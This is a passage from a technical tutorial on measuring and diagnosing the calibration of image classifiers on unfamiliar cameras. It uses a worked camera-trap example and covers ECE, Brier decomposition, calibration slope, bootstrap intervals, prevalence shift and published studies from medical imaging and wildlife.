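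**Equal-count bins** each hold the same number of images, so every point is about equally precise. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) found in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* that these bins also estimate the overall calibration error more accurately than equal-width bins do. However, a bin may have to stretch from 0.2 to 0.8 to collect enough images, and errors in opposite directions can cancel inside it. Tied scores are also a problem, because with five bins of 200 images, the tester would have to split the 300 photographs that scored 0.9 arbitrarily between two bins. The bin edges also differ between cameras unless the tester sets them on the familiar camera and reuses them.

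**The isotonic curve** removes the need to choose bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan call their version CORP, for "consistent, optimally binned, reproducible" and "PAV", the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm that draws the curve. The method assumes only that the true frequency never falls as the score rises. It sorts the images by score and starts with each label, 0 or 1, as its own observed frequency. Wherever a frequency is lower than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two and replaces both with their average, repeating this until the sequence never falls. Suppose four images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and have labels 0, 1, 0 and 1. The second and third are out of order, so they merge, and the resulting frequencies are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

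The merged groups are the bins, and they appear on the diagram as flat stretches. In the Niamey data, the algorithm put all forecasts between about 0.40 and 0.81 from a leading European weather model in one bin, where the observed frequency of rain was 0.48. So a forecast of 0.8 from that model was no better a sign of rain than a forecast of 0.4.

In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, the isotonic curve was closer to the truth than binned diagrams at every sample size they tried, except when the true curve was almost flat. An unfamiliar camera can produce a nearly flat curve if the scores have little to do with what its pictures contain. The assumption that frequency rises with the score can also fail. For example, if a held-out camera's flash washes out some empty frames and the detector scores those frames above all others, the true frequency drops at the top of the range. The isotonic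 curve cannot go down, so the drop appears as a flat stretch, as *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) explains. The curve can also mislead at its ends. If the ten lowest-scoring photographs happen to be empty, it starts at exactly 0, even though ten photographs are weak evidence that the true frequency is 0.

In the example, the observed frequencies already rise from bin to bin on both cameras, so the isotonic curve passes through the same five points. With continuous scores, it is sensible to plot the curve together with a few binned points. Where they disagree, either the binning has produced a false pattern or the curve has smoothed out a real one.

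### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between score and observed frequency. Let N be the number of images, and let bin k have n_k images, mean score s_k and observed frequency f_k. Then

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |f_k − s_k|

where the sum runs over all bins. For the held-out camera,

ECE = 0.25 × 0.12 + 0.15 × 0.06 + 0.15 × 0.04 + 0.15 × 0.14 + 0.30 × 0.22 = 0.132

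It is 0.009 for the familiar camera. The scores are therefore off by an average of 13 percentage points on the held-out camera and about one on the familiar camera.

Comparing the mean score with the prevalence would have missed most of this miscalibration. On the held-out camera, the mean score is 0.520 and the prevalence is 0.466, a difference of 0.054, or 54 pictures in 1,000. The two lowest bins contain 39 more animal pictures than their scores imply, and the three highest contain 93 fewer, so the errors partly cancel in the averages. The ECE adds the sizes of the errors, so it includes all 132 pictures.

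The same cancelling can happen inside a bin. Suppose half the images in a bin score 0.82 and 92% of them contain an animal, while the other half score 0.98 and 88% of them contain one. The mean score and the observed frequency are both 0.90, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Putting all the held-out photographs in one bin would reduce the ECE from 0.132 to 0.054. An ECE therefore means little without the number and type of bins, and the tester should use the same ones for every camera.

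The formula also drops the sign of each gap, so it treats scores that are too high the same as scores that are too low. The difference may matter a great deal to a user of the detector, because low scores lead to missed animals and high scores lead to false alarms. A low ECE also doesn't make a detector useful. A detector that gave every held-out photograph a score of 0.466 would have an ECE of 0.

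### Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the score and the label:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (s_i − y_i)²

Here s_i is the score of image i, y_i is its label, and the sum runs over all images. An image with a score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if it contains an animal and 0.81 if it does not. Lower values are better. The value is 0.147 for the familiar camera and 0.239 for the held-out camera.

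Roschewitz and colleagues describe the Brier score as an alternative to the ECE, which is sensitive to the choice of bins and to small test sets. But it doesn't measure calibration alone. For detectors like the one in the example, whose images all carry exactly their bin's score, it splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between f_k and s_k, weighted by the number of images in each bin. Discrimination is the average squared gap between f_k and the prevalence, weighted the same way. It is large when the scores separate animal pictures from empty ones. Uncertainty is the prevalence times one minus the prevalence, so it doesn't depend on the detector.

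| Camera | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.000 | 0.103 | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| Held-out | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.249 | 0.239 |

The Brier score is 0.092 worse on the held-out camera, but miscalibration accounts for only 0.022 of that. Most of the rest comes from weaker discrimination, which correcting the scores with a rising curve cannot restore. A tester who looked only at the Brier score might blame calibration for the whole difference. Dimitriadis and colleagues report a similar case in Niamey, where two forecasting methods had Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.206 but almost identical miscalibration, 0.018 and 0.017. For continuous scores, they use the isotonic curve instead of bins to split the Brier score into the same three parts: miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty.

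The Brier score also depends on prevalence. A detector that gives every photograph the prevalence as its score has a Brier score of 0.25 if half the photographs contain animals, but 0.0475 if only 5% do. A camera that takes mostly empty frames can therefore look better than another just because animals are rare in its photographs. One remedy is to divide the Brier score by that of the constant detector and subtract the result from 1. This scaled score is 0 for the constant detector and 1 for a perfect one. It is 0.41 on the familiar camera and 0.04 on the held-out camera, so the detector's held-out scores, taken at face value, are hardly more useful than knowing only the prevalence.

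### Calibration slope and intercept

Another way to summarise the diagram is to fit a straight line. The line relates log-odds to log-odds, because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1 and a straight line through them eventually would. The log-odds of a score s are log(s / (1 − s)), which for a two-class network is simply the logit z. The tester fits a logistic regression to the test labels:

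log-odds of an animal = a + b × log-odds of the score

Here b is the calibration slope and a is the intercept. If the detector is calibrated, b is 1 and a is 0. A score of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so saving the network's logits is safer than recovering them from rounded scores.

A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, with high scores too high and low scores too low, while a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. The slope is 0.96 on the familiar camera and 0.46 on the held-out camera, where the intercept is −0.21. The held-out camera's line gives frequencies of 0.23, 0.35, 0.45, 0.54 and 0.69 for the five scores, all within 0.02 of the observed ones, so the slope and intercept describe this diagram well.

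Many medical statisticians instead fix the slope at 1 and calculate the intercept as the amount by which all the log-odds would have to shift for the predicted number of positives to match the observed number. This gives an intercept of −0.02 for the familiar camera and −0.36 for the held-out camera. A negative value means that the scores are too high on average, and a positive value means that they are too low. The two kinds of intercept can differ a lot, so the tester should state which one they are reporting.

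The slope alone can be misleading, because adding the same positive amount to every logit makes every score too high but leaves the slope unchanged. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, found that 30 of 40 recent papers that used the slope interpreted it as a measure of calibration. Van Calster and colleagues use an ovarian cancer model as their case study. Among 894 women, its slope was 0.93, close to the ideal of 1, but its intercept with the slope fixed at 1 was 0.81, and there were 23% more malignant tumours than its scores implied.

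A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 do not guarantee calibration, because the true relation may be a curve that a straight line fits only on average. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues make this point in *Calibration* (2019), but they consider it defensible to report only the slope and intercept when a dataset is too small for a reliable curve. They describe a heart disease model that doctors in Innsbruck tested on 4,888 patients. Its intercept was −1.04 and its slope was 0.63, so its risk estimates were too high and too extreme.

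### Sampling error and the number of images

The observed frequencies would differ somewhat in another 1,000 photographs from the same camera. The tester needs about 323 images in a bin to estimate a frequency near 0.7 to within ±0.05 with 95% confidence, and about 139 for a frequency near 0.9. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many images.

These figures apply to each bin, so the total number of images needed grows with the number of bins. The Senographe Pristina, the scanner with the fewest images in the mammography split that Roschewitz and colleagues used, has 498, which would leave about 100 in each of five equal-count bins. A frequency near 0.7 would then have an interval of ±0.09. For a whole curve, Van Calster and colleagues (2019) cite a suggested minimum of 200 positives and 200 negatives, and add that the right number probably depends on prevalence. The held-out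 camera in the example is well above this minimum, with 466 positives and 534 negatives. If only 5% of a camera trap's pictures showed animals, it would take 4,000 labelled photographs to reach 200 positives.

Estimating the slope takes fewer images if the scores are well spread, and far more if they are not. *External validation of clinical prediction models* reports simulations in which the average 95% interval for the slope was more than 0.5 wide with about 50 positives. With tightly clustered scores, it was more than 1 wide even with about 500 positives. The example's scores are spread very widely, so the slope on the held-out camera has a fairly narrow interval, about 0.38 to 0.54.

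**Consistency bars** approach the same problem from the other side. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, wanted readers to see at a glance how likely the observed frequencies would be if the forecasts were calibrated. Their method simulates a calibrated classifier with the same spread of scores. The R code in *Reliability diagram for probability forecasts* carries it out as follows:

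1. Draw as many scores as there are test images, at random and with replacement, from the real scores.
2. Give each drawn score an invented label, which is 1 with a probability equal to the score. A score of 0.9 therefore gets a 1 nine times out of ten.
3. Sort the results into the usual bins and calculate the observed frequencies.
4. Repeat this 500 times and mark the range that contains the middle 95% of the frequencies in each bin.

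For the top bin on the held-out camera, the bar runs from about 0.87 to 0.93, and the observed 0.68 is far below it. The points at 0.1 and 0.7 are also outside their bars, but those at 0.3 and 0.5 are inside, so the gaps at 0.3 and 0.5 could be due to chance.

A confidence interval around the observed frequency shows where the true frequency might be, while a consistency bar around the diagonal shows where a calibrated classifier's points would usually fall. Either can go on the diagram, but the caption has to identify which is used. With five bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier has about a 23% chance of having at least one point outside its 95% bar, so a single narrow miss is weak evidence. Dimitriadis and colleagues extend confidence intervals to a band around the isotonic curve, and consistency bars to a band around the diagonal.

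### Why a calibrated model has an ECE above zero

Sampling error gives even a calibrated classifier a positive ECE. Some bins come out a little high and others a little low, but the ECE ignores the sign, so these errors add up instead of cancelling. In a bin with n images and a true frequency near 0.5, the average gap from chance alone is about 0.4 / √n. If 1,000 photographs are split evenly, a perfectly calibrated model whose bins all lie near 0.5 therefore has an ECE of about 0.03 with five bins of 200 images, and about 0.09 with 50 bins of 20.

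Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with scores distributed like those of a real network, and used the usual 15 equal-width bins. The ECE was systematically too high. They also used the ECE to choose among three ways of recalibrating ten real networks, and identified the best one for only three networks. With an alternative measure they devised, they identified the best one for seven. It uses as many equal-count bins as possible while the observed frequencies still rise from bin to bin.

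More images reduce the bias only if the number of bins does not grow as fast. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves, for a version of the ECE that squares the gaps, that the bias becomes negligible when the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of images. With very few bins, however, positive and negative gaps cancel within each bin, which can make the ECE too low instead of too high.

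In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) measure calibration error without bins. They fit a correction to the scores on part of the test set, then measure how much it improves the scores on the rest. The improvement estimates the calibration error, since scores that are already calibrated leave nothing to improve. On average, this estimate is never higher than the true error, but it can be lower if the correction is poor. They also prove that no unbiased estimate is possible, even in the simplest case. Their method can report overconfidence and underconfidence separately, which the ordinary ECE does not distinguish.

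A tester who prefers the ordinary ECE can calculate it for each of the simulated test sets used to draw the consistency bars, to see how large it would be by chance. With the example's bin counts, a calibrated detector would average an ECE of about 0.02 on either camera. The held-out camera's 0.132 is far above that. The familiar camera's 0.009 is below it, so the tester has no evidence of miscalibration there, but cannot conclude that the true error is as small as 0.009.

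### Photographs that are not independent

All the intervals so far assume that each photograph is a separate piece of evidence. Dimitriadis and colleagues make the same assumption for their bands and warn that it may not hold in practice. Camera-trap photographs usually violate it, because the detector tends to make the same mistake in every frame of a burst.

Suppose the 300 held-out photographs that scored 0.9 came from 60 bursts of five nearly identical frames. They would carry about as much information as 60 independent photographs, and the interval around 0.68 would widen from 0.63–0.73 to 0.56–0.80. Frames in a real burst differ somewhat, so the correct interval's width would be between those two.

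The tester does not need to guess how similar the frames are. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data many times, takes care of this if it draws whole events instead of single photographs:

1. List all the capture events in the camera's test set.
2. Draw events from the list at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as at the start. Some events will appear twice or more and others not at all.
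3. Take every photograph from the drawn events, repeating those from events drawn more than once, and calculate the observed frequencies, the Brier score and the slope again.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times, and use the range that contains the middle 95% of the results for each figure as its interval.

Events at one site can also resemble each other, because the background stays the same and the same fox may come back every night. If the conclusion is meant to cover new sites, the tester should draw whole sites, with all their events. This requires a reasonable number of sites. Five sites allow only 126 different combinations, too few for a trustworthy interval, however many photographs each site supplied. To compare two cameras that stood side by side, the tester uses the same draw of sites for both and calculates the difference between the cameras for each draw.

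The ECE is an exception, because redrawing the data adds a second round of chance error, so the redrawn values tend to be higher than the original. Comparing the ECE with its simulated chance level works better. The simulation also treats photographs as independent, so the tester should first keep one randomly chosen frame from each event and calculate both the ECE and its chance level from those frames.

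## What the shape of the diagram shows and what it can hide

A reliability curve can be too flat, too steep, displaced to one side, or falling where it should rise. Each shape narrows the possible causes, though seldom to one. Before blaming a new camera, the tester should check the familiar camera's diagram, because a fault in the classifier itself will appear there too. Overfitting is a common fault. Van Calster and colleagues explain that a model too complex for its training data picks up random noise and then gives scores that are too extreme on any new data. In the wildlife example, overfitting cannot be the main problem, because the familiar camera's slope is close to 1.

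### Curves that are too flat or too steep

The held-out camera's fitted line has a slope of 0.46 and an intercept of −0.21, so it crosses the diagonal at a score of about 0.40. Scores above that are too high, and scores below it are too low.

A camera can produce this shape by losing detail that the detector relied on. Suppose that noise or blur makes the score effectively random for 40% of the held-out photographs, and that 40% of those photographs contain an animal. The other 60% behave as they would on the familiar camera. If every score has the same share of spoiled photographs, the frequency at a score of 0.9 is

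0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70

The same calculation gives 0.22, 0.34, 0.46 and 0.58 for the four lower scores. This simple explanation fits all five observed frequencies to within 0.02.

Other explanations could also fit. A camera with stronger contrast might stretch the logits. If it doubled every logit, a photograph that would have scored 0.75 on the familiar camera would score 0.9, but its chance of containing an animal would still be 75%. The AUROC helps distinguish stretched logits from lost detail, because only lost detail lowers it. In the example, the AUROC is 0.86 on the familiar camera and 0.70 on the held-out camera, so stretching cannot be the whole explanation. The held-out photographs may also show smaller or more distant animals, which would lower the AUROC even if the cameras were identical.

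A curve steeper than the diagonal means that the scores are too cautious. If a hazy lens halved every logit, photographs that scored 0.75 would contain an animal 90% of the time. A camera that takes clearer pictures than the training cameras could have a similar effect if the detector became more accurate but its scores stayed the same. A correction fitted to harder pictures could also soften the scores too much. Such caution mostly wastes time, because a project that accepts scores above 0.9 and sends the rest to a human would send many photographs that needed no checking.

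### A curve moved to one side

If the whole curve lies below the diagonal, the scores are too high throughout, and if it lies above, they are too low. One possible cause is a change in prevalence unrelated to how the camera renders a scene.

The effect is easy to calculate if the mix of classes changes but the images within each class look the same. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this assumption with a flu outbreak, in which more people have the disease but it causes a cough as often as before.

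Let π be the prevalence on the familiar camera and π′ the prevalence on the new one. The odds of an event are its probability divided by one minus its probability. Let L(s) be how many times more common the score s is among animal photographs than among empty ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a photograph with score s contains an animal are the odds from the prevalence multiplied by L(s). If the scores are calibrated on the familiar camera, then

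s / (1 − s) = π / (1 − π) × L(s)

On the new camera, L(s) stays the same because the images within each class look the same. The observed frequency f therefore satisfies

f / (1 − f) = π′ / (1 − π′) × L(s)

Dividing the new camera's equation by the familiar camera's removes L(s):

f / (1 − f) = s / (1 − s) × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

If the prevalence falls from 50% to 10% on the new camera, the prevalence odds fall from 1 to 1/9, so the odds for every score are divided by 9. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9, which become 1, or a probability of 0.5, so a photograph from the new camera that scores 0.9 should score 0.5.

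Counting photographs gives the same answer. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 photographs score 0.9 at 50% prevalence, and 90 of those 100 contain an animal. At 10% prevalence, there are a fifth as many animal photographs, so the 90 with an animal become 18. There are 1.8 times as many empty photographs, so the 10 empty ones also become 18. Half of the photographs that score 0.9 now contain an animal. The corrected values for scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 are 0.21, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01.

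A rise in prevalence has the opposite effect, making scores too low. For the retinal camera brand with 65% positives, compared with 31% for the training brand, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a probability of about 0.81 if prevalence were the only difference.

On the log-odds scale, the fall from 50% to 10% subtracts the same amount, log 9 or about 2.2, from every point. The slope stays at 1 and the intercept becomes −2.2. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effect on calibration in 30 medical image tasks. They began with equal numbers in each class and drew increasingly unbalanced test sets, up to ten to one. The calibration error generally grew with the imbalance. Dividing the logits by one fitted number did not correct it, because that changes the curve's slope but cannot add the missing constant.

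### Separating prevalence from an output offset

Now suppose that the prevalence stays at 50%, but the new camera's processing adds 2.2 to every logit. A photograph that would have scored 0.5 on the familiar camera scores 0.9, and its chance of containing an animal is still 50%. Photographs that score 0.7 now contain an animal 21% of the time, and those that score 0.5 do so 10% of the time. The fall in prevalence produced the same frequencies, so the two curves are identical, and testing more photographs would not distinguish them.

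The two causes can also cancel. If the prevalence fell to 10% and the camera subtracted 2.2 from every logit, the points would lie on the diagonal. The detector would look calibrated, but its scores would be far too low once animals were common again.

Offsets of this kind do occur. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) simulated a software update that sharpened the mammograms from one scanner (*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*). The patients came from the same pool as before, but the balance between cancers found and healthy images cleared at a fixed cutoff changed suddenly and substantially.

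Both causes probably played a part in one example from the same study. On an unseen scanner, the AUROC held up but the ECE was 0.29, compared with 0.13 on the reference scanner. Cancer appeared in 1.8% to 1.9% of images from the unseen scanners and in 2.5% from the reference scanner. That difference is much too small to double the ECE, so the new scanner must have changed the scores. The 0.13 on the reference scanner may well be a prevalence effect, because 22.7% of the training images showed cancer.

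Prevalence in the labelled set is the easiest thing to check. The tester calculates how much the change in prevalence should shift the log-odds and compares the result with the intercept. For the wildlife cameras, prevalence was 49.7% on the familiar camera and 46.6% on the held-out one, a difference that lowers the log-odds by 0.12. With the slope fixed at 1, the held-out intercept is −0.36, so the difference in prevalence explains about a third of it, but it does not explain the low slope.

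Sometimes this arithmetic rules out a change in prevalence as the cause of miscalibration. The heart disease model tested in Innsbruck was developed on data from patients of whom 31% had the disease, while 44% of the Innsbruck patients had it. That increase should have made the model's risk estimates too low, if anything, but they were too high, so the error had another cause.

A lower prevalence in the labels can result from labelling errors. If labellers mark blurred shapes as empty, a camera that produces blurrier images will seem to photograph fewer animals.

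With the labels, one can also directly test the assumption behind the prevalence formula by comparing the scores within each class. On the familiar camera, 54% of the animal photographs and 7% of the empty ones scored 0.9. On the held-out camera, the shares were 44% and 18%. A change in prevalence alone would have left both shares unchanged. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) suggests a similar comparison, labelling a second sample from the new data to see which properties stayed stable. It may then be reasonable to assume that those properties also hold in further datasets of the same kind.

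Imaging the same subjects with both cameras holds prevalence constant. The tester then subtracts each subject's familiar-camera logit from their new-camera logit, which requires no labels. A difference of about 2.2 in every pair would mean that the new camera shifts the logits by a constant amount. If the logits hardly differ, the camera is probably not the cause of the miscalibration.

Studies of tissue slides have used such pairs, with mixed results. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found that the AUROC was largely stable on rescanned slides while the probabilities shifted. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), most slides received the same cancer grade on all three scanners, and most of the remaining disagreements were by a single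 grade. The scores could still have shifted even where the grades matched. *UWarp* (2025) compares predictions for 50 breast tissue slides on every pair of five scanners. One scanner agreed less well with the others, which a single average over all pairs would have hidden. Differences were also smaller for whole slides than for small patches, so a paired check should use the unit that users will act on.

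The last check is **AUROC per camera**. Neither prevalence nor a constant offset affects it, so a clear drop suggests lost detail or harder subjects. The table shows the effect each cause would have alone on a detector that starts out calibrated.

| Cause | Curve | Prevalence in labels | AUROC | Logits for the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer animals | Below the diagonal, slope 1 | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |
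| Positive offset | Below the diagonal, slope 1 | Unchanged | Unchanged | All rise by the same amount |
| Stretched logits | Too flat | Unchanged | Unchanged | Move away from 0 in proportion |
| Lost detail | Too flat | Unchanged | Falls | Change by varying amounts |

Without labels, calibration is much harder to check. In *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) trained small networks to tell dividing cells from look-alikes, using two scanners at a time and testing on a third. On one held-out scanner, 35% of the cells were dividing, but the network classified only 21% as positive. They then tried standard methods for estimating prevalence from unlabelled scores, which put it at 4% to 9%. Those methods assume that images within each class look the same across scanners, so the scanner's effect on the scores appeared as a fall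 in prevalence. A correction based on that estimate would have moved the scores further in the wrong direction.

It may help to compare the images as well as the scores. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), describes a method that estimates the new prevalence, resamples the reference images to match it, and tests whether the test images still differ from them. If they do, prevalence cannot be the only cause. On average, the method correctly identified 85% of pure prevalence changes with 500 test images, and it correctly identified 85% of mixed changes with 1,000. However, it relies on a prevalence estimated from scores, the step that failed for Gao and colleagues, and it cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients. A few hundred labels are better evidence if the tester can get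 them.

### A curve that falls

If a reliability curve falls as the score rises, some photographs with high scores are less likely to contain an animal than photographs with lower scores. This usually means that two kinds of picture share the same scores, as with the washed-out flash frames mentioned earlier. Suppose 100 photographs score 0.9 and 90 of them contain an animal. If 50 washed-out empty frames also score 0.9, the frequency drops to 90 out of 150, or 0.60. If the frequency at a score of 0.7 is still 0.70, the curve falls at its upper end.

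When one bin of the diagram dips, the tester should open the pictures in it and count how many capture events they come from. Fifty frames from one night may reflect a one-off problem, while fifty from many sites suggest a fault of the camera. If the camera has separate day and night modes, the detector can also produce a dip by failing in only one of them, which a separate diagram for each mode would show.

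No correction that keeps the images in the same order by score can repair a falling curve. Any such correction would still score the washed-out frames at least as high as the photographs now scored 0.7. The tester has to deal with those frames separately, for example by changing the flash setting or filtering them out before classification.

### Cameras pooled in one diagram

So far the diagrams have covered one camera each. Pooling can make a serious fault almost disappear. Suppose the wildlife project tests 1,000 photographs, 900 from the familiar camera and 100 from the held-out one, with the same frequencies as before. Both cameras give a score of 0.9 to 30% of their photographs, so the pooled frequency in the top bin is

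0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.869

At a score of 0.9, the diagram shows 86.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 91% that includes 90%, but the figure for the held-out camera alone is 68%. The pooled ECE is 0.021, about what a perfectly calibrated detector would get by chance with this many photographs, while the held-out camera's ECE is 0.132. Errors in opposite directions can cancel between cameras, as they can within a bin.

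Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, found this pattern in a much larger set of images. ImageNet-C contains copies of ordinary photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, at five levels of severity. The researchers treated each combination of damage and severity as a domain and the undamaged photographs as one more, for a total of 76. They corrected a network's scores on all the domains pooled together, then drew one diagram for the pool and another for severe Gaussian noise alone. The scores for the noisy pictures were not calibrated, and calibration across the individual domains was much worse than the pooled diagram suggested.

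Artificial damage is only a substitute for real cameras, but pooling works the same way for both. Yu and colleagues propose calculating the ECE for each domain and averaging the results with equal weights, so that large domains don't dominate. The average can still hide one bad camera among many good ones, so the tester should also report each camera's ECE.

### Images without a prediction

A diagram covers only the images that received a score. Some programs return no score when they are unsure, so if the tester's table lists only scored images, the hardest images are left out of the test.

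A study of search-and-rescue robots shows how misleading the result can be. *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, 2026) tested two networks on 52 computer-generated images of a disaster arena and 72 photographs of the physical arena. One network was a segmenter, which labels individual pixels and leaves a pixel blank when its confidence is below a threshold. Its ECE fell from 0.448 on the simulated images to 0.035 on the photographs, and its accuracy rose from 54% to 98.5%.

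ECE was lower on the real images than on the simulated ones, but the segmenter had not improved. It labelled 6.0% of the pixels in the simulated images and 1.0% in the real ones, and that 1.0% were easy pixels with scores near 1. Argüello Ron and colleagues resampled whole images 10,000 times to see how far chance could explain the fall in ECE. The interval for the fall ran from 0.233 to 0.541, so the fall was not due to chance in which images they had. But resampling images does not restore the pixels that the segmenter left blank, so a bootstrap cannot detect this kind of selection.

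The other network was a classifier that had to choose a terrain class for every small patch. Its accuracy fell from 60.4% to 58.1%, and its ECE rose from 0.385 to 0.403. When the researchers resampled individual patches, the interval for the rise in ECE was 0.005 to 0.032. But patches from the same image resemble each other, and when the researchers resampled whole images, the interval widened to −0.022 to 0.059. This interval includes zero, so the study provides no firm evidence that real photographs worsened the calibration of this classifier, which was badly overconfident on both sets.

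The researchers also fitted two corrections on simulated images and applied them unchanged to the real ones. Isotonic regression replaces each score with the frequency on a fitted curve that never decreases, and temperature scaling divides the logits by one fitted number. Both methods helped the classifier and harmed the segmenter. The classifier's ECE fell from 0.403 to 0.071 with isotonic regression and to 0.067 with temperature scaling. The segmenter's ECE rose from 0.035 to 0.248 with isotonic regression and to 0.642 with temperature scaling.

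The segmenter was often confident and wrong on simulated images, so temperature scaling fitted to those images softened its scores heavily. The few pixels it labelled in real photographs were nearly all correct and needed no softening. After scaling, their scores averaged only about 0.34, which was far too cautious.

The study covers one arena, and simulated images probably differ more from photographs than one camera's images differ from another's. A wildlife tester can still make the same mistake if the detector's output file lists only photographs in which it found something. The tester should start from a list of every photograph taken, calculate the share without a score for each camera, and report it next to the ECE. Argüello Ron and colleagues recommend something similar.

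### Classes and subgroups behind a good average

A diagram for one camera, with no images missing, can still average over groups of photographs on which the classifier is calibrated differently. On the familiar wildlife camera, 267 of the 300 photographs that scored 0.9 contained an animal. Suppose 60 of the 300 were taken at night and only 39 of those contained an animal. Then 228 of the other 240 did. Animals would appear in 65% of the night photographs and 95% of the day photographs, but the diagram would show only the combined 89%, which is close to the score of 0.9.

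The terrain classifier in the search-and-rescue study had a similar problem with one class. Its overall ECE rose by 0.018 on real photographs, but the error for "ground" rose from 0.253 to 0.324. The error for "wood" fell slightly, and the errors for grass and gravel stayed below 0.15 on both sets. A robot relying on the score for "ground" would have been worse off than the overall ECE suggested.

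No tester can check every possible group, and Van Calster and colleagues call calibration for every combination of characteristics utopian. Small groups also give imprecise results. For the 60 night photographs, for example, the interval runs from about 53% to 77%. A tester would do better to choose a few groups in advance for which users would act differently or the camera works differently, such as night photographs or a rare species. If the tester searches through 20 groups afterwards, one is likely to look bad by chance.

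### Calibrated scores that are no use

The constant detector described earlier, which gives every held-out photograph a score of 0.466, the prevalence, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a user choose between photographs. A user who keeps photographs with scores of at least 0.5 would discard all 1,000, including the 466 with animals. With the example's overconfident detector, the same user would keep 357 of the animal photographs and 243 empty ones, so that detector is more useful despite its poor calibration.

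When two models rank cases about equally well, calibration can determine which is more useful. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of two heart risk models on two million patients in the United Kingdom. The models had AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but the higher-scoring model overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated model selected 110.

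A correction can also make a poor detector give nearly the same score to every picture. If a thermal camera's scores are unrelated to what is in its pictures, the best-fitting correction moves them all to the prevalence, and the ECE falls almost to zero. The bar chart under the diagram then has one tall bar, and the AUROC stays close to 0.50.

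## How calibration has held up on unfamiliar cameras

Most of the studies in this section held out a whole region, clinic or dataset, so other things changed along with the camera. Calibration usually got worse, sometimes badly, but in one large wildlife study the better networks stayed well calibrated. Two studies compared camera or scanner models more directly, but neither measured calibration.

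### Wildlife cameras

In *SATOYAMACT*, Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026) collected camera-trap pictures from three rural regions of Japan. They used a detection program to crop out the animals, which gave 12,642 crops, about three quarters of them in night infrared. Ecologists checked every label. The researchers held out each region in turn and trained on the other two. Their main classifier was a logistic regression on the output of BioCLIP, a network pretrained to recognise species, whose parameters they left unchanged. It had to distinguish five species: sika deer, raccoon dog, wild boar, macaque and hare.

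| Held-out region | Format | Crops collected | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mie | Photographs | 4,736 | 84% | 0.047 | 0.021 |
| Shizuoka | Video | 2,452 | 82% | 0.069 | 0.031 |
| Wakayama | Video | 5,454 | 59% | 0.088 | 0.147 |

Temperature scaling more than halved the ECE in the two easier regions but raised it sharply in Wakayama. In the search-and-rescue study, it likewise helped one network and harmed the other. The Wakayama classifier called some hares, boars and raccoon dogs deer with scores of 0.97 to 0.99. Temperature scaling may have raised the ECE there by pushing all the scores closer to 0 or 1, which would have made such mistakes even more confident. This is only a guess, because Inoshita and colleagues report neither the temperatures nor which pictures they used to fit them.

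The regions differed in more than their cameras. All the photographs came from Mie and all the video from Wakayama and Shizuoka, so a change of region could also mean a change of format. The animals were mostly raccoon dogs in Mie, deer and boar in Wakayama, and deer and macaques in Shizuoka. Unreliable labels are a less likely explanation for Wakayama's poor results, since two experts who labelled the same crops agreed about as well there (a kappa of 0.69) as in Shizuoka (0.67).

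Two further tests removed some of these differences. The researchers left out the photographs, trained a classifier on video from one region and tested it on video from the other. Accuracy was 53% in Wakayama and 84% in Shizuoka, so the gap in accuracy doesn't depend on mixing photographs with video. Calibration was worse in Shizuoka despite its much higher accuracy, with an ECE of 0.112 compared with 0.073 in Wakayama.

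They also held out one camera position at a time within Wakayama, which kept both region and format the same. The ECE still ranged from 0.039 to 0.153. The highest value came from a position with only 75 crops, where even a calibrated classifier could have an ECE of around 0.1 by chance if the crops were spread over ten bins. The variation among the larger sets is harder to attribute to chance, but it could come from differences in vegetation or species mix between positions.

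A separate test using only deer comes closer to isolating the effect of camera mode. A classifier trained on daytime colour pictures recognised 63% of the deer in night infrared pictures, and one trained on infrared recognised 75% of the deer in daytime colour. The researchers did not report calibration for this test.

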